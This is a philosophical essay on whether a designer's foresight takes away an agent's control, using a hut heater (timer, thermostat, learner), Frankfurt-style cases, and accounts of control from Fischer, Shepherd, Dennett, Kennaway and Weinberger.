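# Whether a designer's foresight removes an agent's own control over its actions

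## What does the question ask, and which designers does it concern?

When philosophers ask whether a person acted freely, they are partly asking whether she was in control of what she did. An old worry about control is that if somebody knows beforehand everything an agent will do, the agent's actions can seem settled before it acts. The worry grows when whoever knows this also made the agent because of what it would do. Most of the literature uses imaginary people whom a goddess designs or neuroscientists rewire. A heater in a mountain hut is an easier case to start with because it doesn't provoke indignation.

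### Three devices, one set of actions

A builder wants a hut to stay between 18 and 20 degrees Celsius for the next three nights. She knows what the weather will be each hour, how fast the hut loses heat and how much heat the heater gives off, so she can work out when the heater should run. She has three devices to choose from.

The timer has no thermometer and follows a fixed list of times, turning the heater on at 21:10, off at 21:50, and so on until the third morning. The thermostat instead responds to temperature, turning the heater on when the room falls to 18 degrees and off when the room reaches 20. The learner starts with the thermostat's rule, but it also records how the heater affects the room and would change the rule if that effect changed. If someone rewired the heater to blow cold air, the thermostat would keep chilling the hut all night, while the learner would eventually stop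 turning the heater on in a cold room.

The builder wrote the timer's list by calculating when the thermostat would switch, and all three nights go as she calculated. Nobody leaves the door open, the heater works, and the learner's records give it no reason to revise anything. So all three devices switch the heater at the same moments, and nobody could tell from the log of those moments alone which device produced it.

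On other nights the devices would have parted company. A claim of that kind is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had circumstances been different from what they were. "Had the third night been ten degrees colder, the heater would have run for longer" is true if the thermostat is in the hut and false if the timer is. Each device also has a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every situation it might meet, including situations that never arise. In the timer's policy only the clock matters. The three policies differ and yet prescribe the same actions for everything these nights contain. (How often each device would succeed on other nights is a count for the next section.)

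Which of the devices controls the temperature? A working definition of control, necessarily a loose one, is bringing something to a goal, or keeping it there, in a way that does not depend on luck. In *The Contours of Control*, Joshua Shepherd complains that philosophers have named guidance control, executive control, attentional control and many other kinds without giving a general account of control itself. He gives the example of a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings, and hits a home run. The batter intended the home run and his swing caused it, but he had almost no control over it. The timer is harder to classify. Its success does not depend on luck, but that is because its builder, rather than the timer itself, worked everything out.

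Shepherd also holds that anything unable to exercise some control is not an agent. If he is right, an agent that lost all its control to a designer's foresight would no longer be an agent, only a mechanism that carries out the designer's plan.

### Four people who might have known

Here, a designer is someone who makes an agent or device, or sets the conditions that form it. "The designer knew what it would do" can mean several things, which are easiest to tell apart if we keep the thermostat in the hut and change the people around it.

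An onlooker who designed nothing sits on the opposite ridge with the forecast and a wiring diagram, and predicts to the minute when the heater will switch on and off. The heater would come on at the same times without her. Her knowing that it will come on at 21:10 implies only that it will, since nobody can know a falsehood, and not that it has to, though that inference is tempting. Had the room been warmer at 21:10, the heater would have stayed off, and she would have predicted that instead. The philosopher Neil Levy notes that foreknowledge, like determinism, looks like a threat to control in particular, because it is plausible that people lack some kind of control if what they will do is settled before they make up their minds.

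Another builder installs the thermostat without having seen a forecast. She may understand it perfectly and be able to list what it would do at any temperature, which is foresight of the policy. But she lacks foresight of the course, which is knowledge of what the device will do in the circumstances that actually arise. Someone can also have foresight of the course without foresight of the policy. A person who has run a sealed device through a simulation of the three nights knows what it will do on those nights, but may have no idea what it would do on a fourth.

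The foreseeing builder uses the forecast to work out the course, and installs the device because of what she foresees. Her knowledge, unlike the onlooker's, is among the causes of what happens in the hut, because given another forecast she might have set the dial differently or picked another device. She does nothing on the nights themselves. The philosopher Alfred Mele's goddess Diana, who assembles a human embryo so that the grown man will perform one particular act thirty years later, is a designer of this sort. A builder who foresees the course but installs the thermostat only because it was cheap is a mixed case, since she affected what happens in the hut but her foresight played no part in it.

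The last designer is the standby builder, who does everything the foreseeing builder does and then waits outside with a thermometer and an override switch. She would take over if the hut got too cold, but it never does, so she never touches the switch. Because she can monitor the temperature as it changes, she could keep the hut warm even if the forecast turned out wrong. Harry Frankfurt described a similar figure in a famous 1969 case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry retells. Black stands ready to make Jones perform a certain act, but sees that Jones will do it unprompted and does not intervene. Many readers judge that Jones is responsible even though he could not have done anything else. Frankfurt later said that his main point was the difference between making an act unavoidable and bringing it about. The standby builder makes a warm hut close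 to unavoidable, but on these nights the thermostat switches the heater.

The question mainly concerns the foreseeing builder. The onlooker has the same knowledge but doesn't make the agent. If foresight alone removed an agent's control, the onlooker's foresight would remove it too, and hardly anyone believes that. The claim to test is therefore that foresight removes control when the person who foresees the agent's actions also makes the agent because of what they foresee. The standby builder also has the power to interfere, so any control she has over the agent may come entirely from her switch rather than her foresight.

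In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, John Martin Fischer presents a similar series of cases with human parents. John and Mary conceive a son, Ernie, despite using contraception. Thirty years later Ernie performs some act, and Fischer stipulates that he meets whatever conditions for free action a defender of free will in a determined world would set. Fischer then changes the parents' attitudes in steps. First they want a child, then they want a specific kind of child, then they time the conception in the belief that this will ensure how Ernie later behaves, and finally they intend that very act. In a companion pair of cases, a mindless robot implants the embryo after a random-number generator produces a 1, and then Diana implants it according to her detailed plan. Fischer finds no reason at any step to change his verdict on Ernie, because he takes the basis of Ernie's responsibility to be "local",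 meaning that it lies in how the adult comes to act.

The series is persuasive in showing that each step is small, but it gives weaker support for the final verdict. Fischer grants that a reader who starts with the goddess and works back towards the ordinary parents can apply the opposite verdict to each case, and he says that his own starting verdict rests on arguments he has given elsewhere.

These designers all differ from someone who alters an agent that already exists. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, call this mid-life manipulation and distinguish it from original design, which is finished before the agent exists. Their main example of mid-life manipulation is Mele's Sweet Sally, a gentle woman whose values a team of psychologists replaces overnight with those of a murderer. The equivalent in the hut example is a stranger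 who breaks in at midnight and turns the dial down to 5. Original design is the harder case for anyone who thinks the designer has taken something away, because the agent, unlike Sally, had no earlier character to override.

### Determinism, with and without a designer

Philosophers usually set Diana's story in a deterministic world so that she can foresee a person's whole life with certainty. In such a world, the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, so only one future is possible. Compatibilism is the view that free action and responsibility can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism denies this. A well-known incompatibilist argument, which Peter van Inwagen put into its standard form, is that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither of those is up to us, our acts aren't either. Compatibilists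 have had replies since the Stoics. A common one, found in Hobbes and Hume, is that a person whose choices have causes still does as she chooses, whereas a person in chains does not.

Whether the world is deterministic is a separate question from whether anyone can foresee what will happen in it. A deterministic world might contain nobody able to predict anything, and most people can foresee what an old friend will order for lunch without holding any view about the laws of nature. Determinism and foresight are easy to confuse here because Diana's story contains both. A reader who feels that Ernie is not in control may be reacting to the determinism, the foresight, Diana's purpose, or the fact that she made him.

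This confusion bears on the best-known use of such stories, the manipulation argument. As De Marco and Cyr outline it, the argument has two premises: the manipulated or designed agent is neither free nor responsible, and no difference relevant to freedom or responsibility separates this agent from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world. It follows that ordinary agents in such a world are not free or responsible either. Anyone who accepts the second premise agrees that having a designer makes no difference to an agent's freedom or responsibility. If the argument is right, Ernie lacks freedom, but he would lack it just as much if Diana had never existed. Anyone who believes that the designer's foresight and purpose themselves take away the agent's freedom must reject the second premise, as some compatibilists do in reply to the argument.

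### Control and moral responsibility

The manipulation argument is about freedom and responsibility, as is much of the writing on designed agents. A person is morally responsible for an act, roughly, when praise or blame for it would be fitting. Rudy-Hiller (2022), in *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, reports that philosophers usually think an agent is responsible for an act if and only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect lacks the required knowledge. Control is required because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism, it seems unreasonable to blame a person who was never in control of what she did.

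In the designer cases, authors generally assume that the agent knew enough to be responsible. De Marco and Cyr conclude that if the agent is not responsible, she must lack the necessary freedom or control. Fischer, who also works within this scheme, holds that responsibility requires what he calls guidance control. A person has guidance control when she acts from a mechanism that is her own and that responds suitably to reasons.

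On this scheme, an agent without control is not responsible, but an agent that is not responsible may still control a good deal. People generally hold that toddlers lack the capacities moral responsibility requires, as do animals, yet a toddler can steer a spoon to her mouth. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, though nobody blames it for anything. So showing that a designed agent is not to blame does not show that it lacks control. De Marco and Cyr, in their survey, mention two other explanations of our reactions to manipulated people. Fischer proposes that these reactions track autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require. Others suggest that anger at the manipulator distorts our view of the victim. De Marco and Cyr's variant without a manipulator can be used to check the second explanation. In it, a freak electromagnetic storm does to a woman called Natalie what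 the psychologists did to Sally, so anger at a manipulator cannot be why a reader still excuses her.

Philosophers use the word "control" in different senses. Some mean the power to have done otherwise, which on one common reading means otherwise given exactly the same past and laws. Nothing in a deterministic world has that power, including a thermostat. On the working definition above, the thermostat controls the hut's temperature whether or not determinism is true. Daniel Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, is closer to this second usage. He insists that causation and control are different things, and he understands free will as an ability to control oneself that does not depend on whether determinism is true. Two people can disagree about whether Ernie has control simply because they mean different powers by the word.

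### Where the control might be

Suppose the foreseeing builder has installed her device and gone home. There are three things one could say about who controls what it does.

One could say that control has passed to the designer, and that the device is her instrument. Susan Wolf comes near this view in her discussion of an android. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* reports that she concludes from the nature of the android's programming that it is not a free and responsible being, and that the only attitude true to the facts is the "objective" one, which leaves no room for resentment or gratitude. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, describe a family of views based on the related idea that being subject to another agent's will significantly affects one's own freedom. These are claims about the agent's freedom and responsibility.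 The further claim that the designer acquires whatever control the agent lacks needs its own argument.

Another view is that the agent keeps control. Frankfurt defends the matching view about responsibility most bluntly. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* supplement quotes, he accepts that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and holds that this person is then responsible for what the character leads to. He argues that circumstances we do not control shape all of us, and that it does not matter whether those circumstances are natural forces or somebody's deliberate design.

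Control could also belong to both the designer and the agent, since the working definition doesn't limit it to one party. Whoever sets the dial at 19 has a say in how warm the hut will be, and the thermostat still keeps it there. Some of the writers in De Marco and Cyr's survey argue similarly that readers see that the manipulator is to blame and wrongly infer that the victim is not. The difficulty is to say exactly what the two parties share. If the builder controls which device goes into the hut and the device controls the temperature, each controls a different thing, and someone who thinks that control stays with the agent could agree with all of this.

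## What makes something controlled rather than merely caused?

The builder is one of the causes of everything the heater does, whichever device she installs. So are the weather and the factory that made the switch. If being a cause were enough for control, all of these would control the heater, and in a deterministic world so would the state of the universe a thousand years ago. Hardly anyone would say that about a heater, yet people say something similar about themselves when they worry that their genes and upbringing control them. What else does a cause need to count as a controller?

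### Dennett's bullet

One answer is that control requires feedback. Dennett argued for this in his 2019 Amherst lecture and again in *Herding Cats and Free Will Inflation*, which he gave to the American Philosophical Association in Chicago in February 2020. On his view, a controller monitors the thing it controls and adjusts its interventions in response. Someone aiming a rifle does this while she lines up the sights. After she fires, she can still watch the bullet but can't correct its course the way a remote pilot can correct a drone's, so she no longer controls the bullet even though she caused its flight.

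Dennett applies the same test to the past. "Your past does not control you", he tells the philosopher Gregg Caruso in a published exchange. To control you, it would have to monitor your behaviour and adjust its interventions, which Dennett calls nonsense. If determinism is true, events in 1990 and the laws of nature together fix whether you take a job today. But those events can't change in response to what you do now, so by Dennett's test they don't control your decision.

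This is a good reply to anyone who pictures the past as a puppeteer, but it's less clear that Caruso does. Dennett quotes him as claiming that the way we are is ultimately the result of factors beyond our control. That could be true even if those factors don't control us, since nobody chose her own genes, for example. Dennett answers that the claim is true only of people who could not become autonomous during childhood, and that normal people can control themselves in all but the most extreme circumstances. He seems right about control, since a person can manage her temper without having chosen the temper she was born with, but Caruso could still doubt that this is enough to make anybody blameworthy.

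A designer is a harder case than the past, because a designer has purposes and can monitor things. But the foreseeing builder has gone home. For three nights she gets no news from the hut and can do nothing about it, so she is like someone who has already fired. By Dennett's test she does not control the heater on those nights, however much she knew beforehand. *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020) transcribes part of a podcast in which Dennett describes parents similarly. He tells the physicist Sean Carroll that parents eventually have to launch their children, who are then autonomous and no longer guided missiles.

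The comparison with the bullet is limited because nobody steers a bullet in flight, whereas a launched child can see how things are going and change course. So besides showing that the launcher has lost control, one has to show that the thing launched has some.

The chapter *Free Will*, from Open Book Publishers, draws a similar contrast between two kinds of autonomy. A light bulb has the inflexible kind, because its design lets it work by itself when supplied with electricity. Living things have the adaptive kind, because they anticipate events and adjust. The chapter also raises the worry that if nothing can interrupt the causal loop, feedback is as deterministic as anything else, and human self-control may be only a more complex version of what machines do. Dennett can accept this, because he claims only that most causal chains lack the feedback that control needs.

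### What a control system needs

"Feedback" is still a rather vague word, and a dispute that began in the comments under an online essay helps to make it more precise. In *Control*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2022) tries out several definitions of control, including one element making another do something and one element modifying the state of another. He isn't satisfied with them, because they rely on words such as "makes" and "determines" that also need explaining, and some of them would imply that a message controls anyone who reads it and changes her mind.

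Richard Kennaway replied that most of these definitions describe causation. Water that freezes in a crack may split a rock, but the ice doesn't control the rock. Slate workers leave slabs out on winter nights so that the frost will split them into thin sheets. The workers are controlling something, because they do whatever it takes to get the slate into the form they want. His other example is an avalanche heading for a village. The avalanche determines what happens to the village, but it would take the same course if the village weren't there, and it wouldn't veer to hit the village if it were about to miss.

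Kennaway lists five things that must be present for control:

1. a variable to control;
2. a means of sensing that variable;
3. a reference value for it;
4. a range of actions that influence it;
5. a rule that takes the sensed value and the reference value and picks an action that tends to bring them closer together.

The thermostat has all five, and one can point at most of them. The timer has no sensor, and its rule never mentions temperature. If the hut were already sweltering at 21:10, the timer would turn the heater on regardless, much as the avalanche would roll through an empty valley. The builder who installed the timer, on the other hand, looks like the slate workers. She used something that controls nothing in order to get a result she wanted, so Kennaway could credit her with the control that he would deny to the timer. How much to credit her with when she installs the thermostat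 is less obvious, because then her tool is a controller as well. (Benson-Tilsen remarks that control isn't conserved, so the thermostat's having some needn't leave her with less.)

Benson-Tilsen replied that this is a fine notion of control but doesn't answer his question about what determines the directions in which a mind pushes the world. Nobody can yet look at a human mind and pick out the sensor, the reference value and the rule. Kennaway proposes that the mind and body consist of a very large number of control systems in layers, with the higher ones supplying reference values to the lower ones, but he admits that the upper layers are speculative. This limits what we can learn from the hut about Ernie, the man whom the goddess Diana designs in Mele's story. Ernie controls his posture and his blood sugar in Kennaway's sense, but we can only guess whether his decisions come from the same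 sort of machinery.

### How often would it have worked?

Shepherd's account of control is counterfactual and does not refer to sensors. On this account, an agent's degree of control over carrying out an intention is its success rate across a "sufficiently large and well-selected set" of circumstances in which it has that intention and acts on it. The hopeless batter who hit a home run with his eyes shut would have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher or one mile an hour faster, so he lacked what Shepherd calls flexible repeatability.

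Shepherd illustrates this with a dart player, Bill, who aims at the bullseye in a hundred different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times, and lands within five inches 82 times, so his success rate is 0.11 for the bullseye and 0.46 and 0.82 by the easier standards. Shepherd also gives a version of the account for goals, which doesn't require the agent to have any particular intention. Even that version is about agents who try to reach their goals, so applying it to the hut extends it to a timer, which doesn't try to do anything, but the successes can be counted in the same way.

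Suppose each of the three nights is either cold or mild, which gives eight possible sequences, and the actual one is cold, mild, cold. The hut should stay between 18 and 20 degrees. Assume the heating for a cold night would make the hut too hot on a mild night, and the heating for a mild night would leave it too cold on a cold one. The timer's list is set for cold, mild, cold, so it keeps the hut in range on all three nights in only one of the eight sequences. The thermostat does so in all eight, although the two devices act alike in the actual sequence.

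As with Bill's wider rings, an easier standard makes the timer look better. It gets at least two nights right in 4 of the 8 sequences, and at least one night right in 7.

The timer's score would also be 1 in 8 if the builder had never seen a forecast and had simply guessed the right list. That may look like a defect, since the first timer's success was no accident and the second's was. But the question was how much control the timer has, and the two timers are identical. The builder's knowledge explains why the right list is in the hut. It doesn't enable the timer to do anything that the lucky one can't. Nor does her knowledge take anything away from the thermostat, which would have coped with all eight sequences whether or not anybody knew which of them was coming. (The count holds the timer's list fixed. If the builder could rewrite the list for each forecast, we would be measuring her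 as well.)

All these figures depend on which circumstances go into the set. If it contains only the actual sequence, the timer and the thermostat both score 1 out of 1. Suppose each night at the hut has a 90 per cent chance of being cold, independently of the others. If the list is for three cold nights, the timer would succeed about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) in a set that mirrors the local climate. If we instead run each of the eight sequences twice, once with the heater's switch wired normally and once with "on" and "off" reversed, the thermostat succeeds in only 8 of the 16 runs, while the learner could work out the reversal after a bad start. We can even rig a set in the timer's favour by keeping the weather as it was and placing a hot lamp beside the thermometer.

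Shepherd accepts that the measure varies like this. He calls a set well selected if it gives an interesting measure of an agent's control, and he adds two constraints. First, the set must be large enough for the statistics to mean something. We learn nothing useful about how lucky the batter was from a set of two cases, one in which he hits his home run and one in which he misses the ball. Eight is not many either, though each sequence can represent all the slightly different nights that fit the same pattern. Second, whoever chooses the set must hold the agent's own powers fixed in some principled way, since tools and injuries change what people can do.

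Different sets of circumstances also give different measures of control. Shepherd measures what he calls narrow control by keeping the surroundings constant and varying only the agent's condition, and wide control by varying the surroundings. A timer with an accurate clock has excellent narrow control over the hut's temperature but poor wide control. Shepherd's basketball player Nic makes 91 per cent of his free throws, but he has been missing the ones that decide games, so his figure would be much lower for a set made up of tense endings. Shepherd doesn't think that talk of how much control somebody has in total refers to anything precise.

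An agent's control depends partly on which set of circumstances we choose, but once we have chosen one, how well the agent does across it is a matter of fact. Anyone who claims that a designed agent has no control should therefore be able to describe a reasonable set of circumstances in which the agent fails. A set containing only the circumstances the designer foresaw is far too small by Shepherd's standard, and the agent may well succeed in all of them.

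Shepherd's examples seem at odds with Dennett's bullet example. A dart in mid-air is just as far beyond the player's reach, yet Shepherd measures Bill's control by where it lands. Dennett could say that Bill controls the throw but not the flight, which would leave little disagreement. The accounts differ over anything that would succeed in a wide range of circumstances without sensing which of them it was in. Most things can't do that, since coping with varied weather, for example, normally requires some way of detecting how the weather has affected the room. But a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from wherever one puts it, and few people would say that it controls its position.

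### Controlling a variable without fixing it

The marble in the bowl also raises a difficulty for feedback, because something like feedback is at work there. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger 2025) discusses a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If someone turns the tap up, the water rises, and the added pressure at the drain pushes more water out until the outflow matches the inflow again. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that a change in a quantity sets off effects that oppose further change. Weinberger argues that such feedback is common in simple stable systems, so it can't be what distinguishes a control system. One difference, from Kennaway's list, is that the tub has no reference value, so the water settles at a different depth for each tap setting and none of those depths is the correct one.

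Weinberger mainly argues against another idea, that to control a variable is to hold it at a fixed value. Researchers who study causation often speak of intervening on a variable, which means setting its value from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Weinberger uses the Watt governor, a device for regulating steam engines, to argue that a controller doesn't do this to the thing it controls. The governor's spindle turns at a rate proportional to the engine's speed and carries two balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms move a valve so that it lets in less steam. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve lets in more.

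Writers usually describe the governor as keeping the engine's speed constant when its workload changes. Weinberger points out that it doesn't, and that it couldn't work if it did. The angle of the arms both registers the speed and sets the valve, so the governor can supply extra steam for a heavier load only if the engine runs a little slower. What it achieves is a match between steam and load. If ω is the engine's speed, P₁ the turning force from the steam, P the opposing force from the load and I the rotational inertia, then

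I · dω/dt = P₁ − P

The speed stops changing when the left-hand side is zero, which happens only when P₁ equals P. So the engine settles at a speed that depends slightly on the load, with just enough steam to carry that load.

Now suppose that another machine holds the speed at the desired value. The balls stay where they are, the valve doesn't move, and the steam supply no longer follows the load. The speed is exactly right, but the governor is no longer controlling it. Similarly, the hut's temperature has to vary between 18 and 20 degrees for the thermostat to do anything. If somebody pumped in air to hold the room at exactly 19, the thermostat would never switch, whatever the weather.

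The fear of a designer's foresight may be a fear of intervention in this sense. If Diana had fixed Ernie's act the way someone clamps an engine, his reasons would have had no influence on what he did. But a designer can plan an act without intervening like this. The builder who foresees when the heater will run needs the link between a cold room and the heater to stay intact, because she used that link in her calculation. The timer lacks that link, and would lack it even if nobody had foreseen anything.

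Weinberger uses "control" more broadly than Kennaway would. He says that the workload can be used to control the steam supply, meaning that anyone who changes the load will change the steam. In that sense, someone who could alter the weather could use it to control the heater. Kennaway would say that the weather itself merely causes the heater to run, because it does not act to keep the hut at any particular temperature.

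### Open to whom?

Another proposed condition on control, that the agent's goals not be a foregone conclusion, looks much more vulnerable to a designer's foresight. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. They wrote this definition for debates about people losing control because of AI, but intend it to apply to governments and schoolteachers too. Travelling faster than light doesn't qualify because it isn't attainable, and winning the lottery doesn't because nobody can do it reliably without cheating. A daily sunrise is both attainable and reliable, but humanity doesn't control it, so they also exclude foregone conclusions.

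Chin and colleagues count a goal as a foregone conclusion when inaction would reliably achieve it, as with the sun rising. The warm hut doesn't meet this definition, because the hut would get cold if the heater stayed off. The builder knew that it would be warm, but only because she was sure that the thermostat would act. A perfect foreseer would know every outcome in advance, but a goal doesn't have to be open to everybody who might know about it. If it did, the onlooker on the ridge could end the thermostat's control by reading a wiring diagram and restore it by forgetting what she had read, which can't be right.

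The agent's own knowledge may matter more. Brincker (2015), in *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, describes Dennett's position that even if people can't do otherwise from a God's-eye perspective, they have real options from their own limited one, and that free will depends on these options. Critics reply that this makes free will an illusion. A thermostat controls temperature without having a perspective, so control in general can't require options in this sense. Deliberation could still require them, since someone weighing two jobs has to treat both as possible. Diana's knowledge of which job Ernie will take doesn't interfere with that, provided she keeps it to herself.

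Whether an outcome is a foregone conclusion also depends on whose inaction counts. Once the builder has installed the thermostat, the hut stays warm even if she sleeps through all three nights, so from then on its warmth looks like a foregone conclusion for her, though not for the thermostat. Chin and colleagues would probably reject this, because they distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach the goal, and the builder's system keeps acting while she sleeps. In their terms, she is in control, and the thermostat, which can't choose goals, is only her system. However, they allow an entity to be its own system, and a grown man who sets and pursues his own goals would seem to qualify no matter who arranged his conception. Someone who disagrees will say that Diana set Ernie's goals for him.

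The timer fits Chin and colleagues' scheme less well. The builder uses it to reliably get the warm hut she wanted, which is all their short definition requires. But they also hold that being in control takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which should keep running until the system reaches its goal. The timer senses nothing, and if the builder's look at the forecast counts as sensing, she did it only once. Ordinarily nobody could succeed reliably that way, so anyone who met the definition would also be running the loop. The builder meets the definition without keeping the loop running because her forecast is perfect.

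The inaction test also fails in some cases. Suppose the standby builder is waiting outside with her override switch. The hut would then stay warm even if the thermostat did nothing, so by this test its warmth is a foregone conclusion for the thermostat, even though the thermostat does all the switching.

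## Does control depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances?

Shepherd's measure of control counts over a whole set of circumstances, but an older test uses only one. An agent was in control of an act, on this test, if it would have acted otherwise had it chosen to, or had it had good reason to. Philosophers long used the test to explain what "could have done otherwise" means. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Kadri Vihvelin traces it to G. E. Moore's *Ethics* of 1911. Compatibilists like the test because an agent can pass it even if determinism is true. Even if the past and the laws of nature rule out a driver's turning left today, it can still be true that she would have turned left had she chosen to.

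If the test for control is whether a device would have acted differently at another temperature, a thermostat passes, although it makes no choices, and a timer fails. At first sight, the builder's forecast of what each device would do doesn't change either result.

The test gives both false positives and false negatives. A woman terrified of dogs might have stroked the dog had she chosen to, so she passes the test, but she lacks control because her terror keeps her from ever choosing to. Other agents have control and fail the test. Suppose a neighbour fits a cut-out that would disconnect the thermometer if the temperature outside fell below minus 20, which it never does. "Had it been minus 25, the thermostat would have run the heater for longer" is now false, yet during these three nights the thermostat works exactly as it did before the neighbour came.

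This problem arises for dispositions in general. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. Philosophers say that the foam masks the fragility. They call a disposition finkish if the conditions that would test it would also remove it, as the cut-out would remove the thermostat's response to extreme cold. Vihvelin notes that, because of such cases, philosophers no longer assume that having a disposition simply means that one would behave in a certain way under certain conditions. She adds that these cases resemble the best-known story in the literature on responsibility.

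### Black and Jones

That is the story of Black and Jones, which resembles the earlier case of the standby builder. It comes from Frankfurt (1969), *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, which argues against the principle that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt begins with a man who decides to do something for his own reasons and then receives a terrible threat demanding that he do it. If the man panics, forgets his decision and obeys, the threat excuses him. But if he acts on his earlier decision, the threat doesn't explain what he did, and Frankfurt sees no reason to excuse him, even though he would have given in to the threat if he hadn't already decided. A critic could reply that this man was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty.

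To block that reply, Frankfurt introduces Black, who waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones will not choose the act Black wants, he will make Jones choose and perform it, whether by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Frankfurt leaves the method open so that readers can supply one that fits their own theory of what makes a person unable to do otherwise. Black never has to intervene, because Jones performs the act for his own reasons.

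Frankfurt grants that what Jones does is not up to him, though whether he does it unaided is. But without Black, Jones would act in the same way for the same reasons, so Frankfurt thinks it pointless to give Black any weight when we judge Jones. Frankfurt proposes replacing the old principle with a weaker one, that a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

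Black has both foresight and the power to step in. If he had only the foresight, he would be in the same position as the onlooker on the ridge, and Jones could still do everything he could have done if Black were absent.

Something can have the power to stop an agent without foreseeing what the agent will do. In John Locke's seventeenth-century example, a man wakes in a room that he doesn't know is locked, finds the company pleasant and stays. He can't leave, but he can still decide to go and try the handle. Vihvelin calls this conditional intervention, because the start of a contrary choice or act triggers it. Such an intervention can defeat an attempt but can't prevent one from beginning.

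With both, Black can act sooner. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to decide one way and never when he is about to decide the other. Black could then use this sign to predict the decision and step in before Jones starts deciding. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could reliably predict an undetermined choice. Frankfurt uses the twitch to give Black a basis for prediction without assuming determinism. Vihvelin calls this kind of early action "counterfactual intervention". Nearly everyone in the dispute has assumed that it leaves Jones no alternative.

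Vihvelin thinks they are wrong, and uses a bet to argue the point. Each evening she bets heads on the toss of a fair coin, and you bet tails. Her friend Black can predict the toss that morning. If he foresees tails, he fixes the coin or the table so that the coin must land heads. If he foresees heads, he does nothing. Either way, he has finished by noon. Tonight's toss was one he left alone, and the coin landed heads. Vihvelin holds that she won fairly, since this coin had a 0.5 chance of landing tails on this toss. You would be foolish to go on betting, because the coin never will land tails while Black is around, but it doesn't follow that it never can. It could have landed tails on the evenings when he did nothing, though it had to land heads on the evenings when he interfered.

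Her opponents can answer that the surroundings are part of the toss, and that with Black present no evening could have ended in tails. They and Vihvelin then disagree about what to hold fixed, not about the coin. On both views, the prediction alone doesn't rule out any outcome. If Black could foresee the toss but couldn't control how it landed, only a fatalist, who thinks that whatever will happen has to happen, would say that tails was impossible. Foresight only helps Black time the use of a power that he already has.

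### Guiding a car that could only go right

Peter van Inwagen replied to Frankfurt that Jones did have an alternative. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, discusses this reply using a version of the story in which Black is a neurosurgeon. Black's computer monitors Jones's brain and would make him vote for Reagan if he showed any inclination towards Carter, but Jones votes for Reagan on his own. Van Inwagen held that events with different causes are different events, so a vote caused by the computer would have been a different vote, and Jones could have avoided the one he actually cast. Fischer objects that if the computer had intervened, it would have overridden Jones's reasoning. Something different would have happened, but Jones would not have been deliberately doing something different. Fischer later called such alternatives "flickers of freedom", too slight to explain why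 Jones is responsible.

In 1982 Fischer still used "control" to mean freedom to do otherwise, so he described Frankfurt as separating responsibility from control. He later decided that there are two kinds of control and that Frankfurt had separated responsibility from only one of them. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the difference with two cars. In the first, the driver steers to the right and could have steered to the left. In the second, he steers to the right in the same way, but the steering has a hidden fault. If he had tried to go in any other direction, the car would have veered right exactly as it does now. The driver guides the car in both cases, and Fischer calls this guidance control. Only in the first car does the driver also have regulative control, the power to guide the car differently. Jones, with Black ready to intervene, is like the second driver. Fischer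 holds that responsibility requires only guidance control.

In a 1978 paper that Di Nucci (2013) discusses in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Frankfurt describes a driver who coasts downhill without touching anything, content with the car's speed and direction. Frankfurt holds that the driver is still guiding the car because he is ready to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so fairly effectively. On this view, someone can control a movement without doing anything to it, because of what he would do in other circumstances.

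By that standard, Fischer's second driver counts as guiding the car only if we set aside the hidden fault in his steering and ask what he would do with the steering that is in fact working. If a gust pushed him too far to the right, he would try to steer back, but the fault would stop him. Fischer needs to justify setting the fault aside.

### Keeping the mechanism fixed

He and Mark Ravizza supplied one in a 1998 book, also called *Responsibility and Control*. The relevant condition on guidance control here is responsiveness to reasons, rather than ownership, and they apply it to the mechanism that produces the act. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way an act comes about. Jones acts from ordinary practical reasoning. Electrodes would be a different mechanism, so when we ask whether Jones would have responded to a good reason for voting the other way, we keep his ordinary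 reasoning in place and leave the electrodes out. Similarly, we would take the glass out of its foam before asking whether it would break.

Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness into receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz and wouldn't stop for $100, but needs money and would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 and no other sum, not even $1,001, we would doubt her sanity, so Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to follow an intelligible pattern that includes some moral reasons. They set a much lower standard for reactivity. If Matilda heard that her mother was badly hurt, she might admit that she ought to go but keep dancing, which would make her receptive to that reason but not reactive to it. Fischer and Ravizza can't require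 agents to react to every good reason, because then anyone who knowingly did wrong would lack control and escape blame. They require only that the mechanism would react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, which they take to show that it has a general capacity to react to such reasons.

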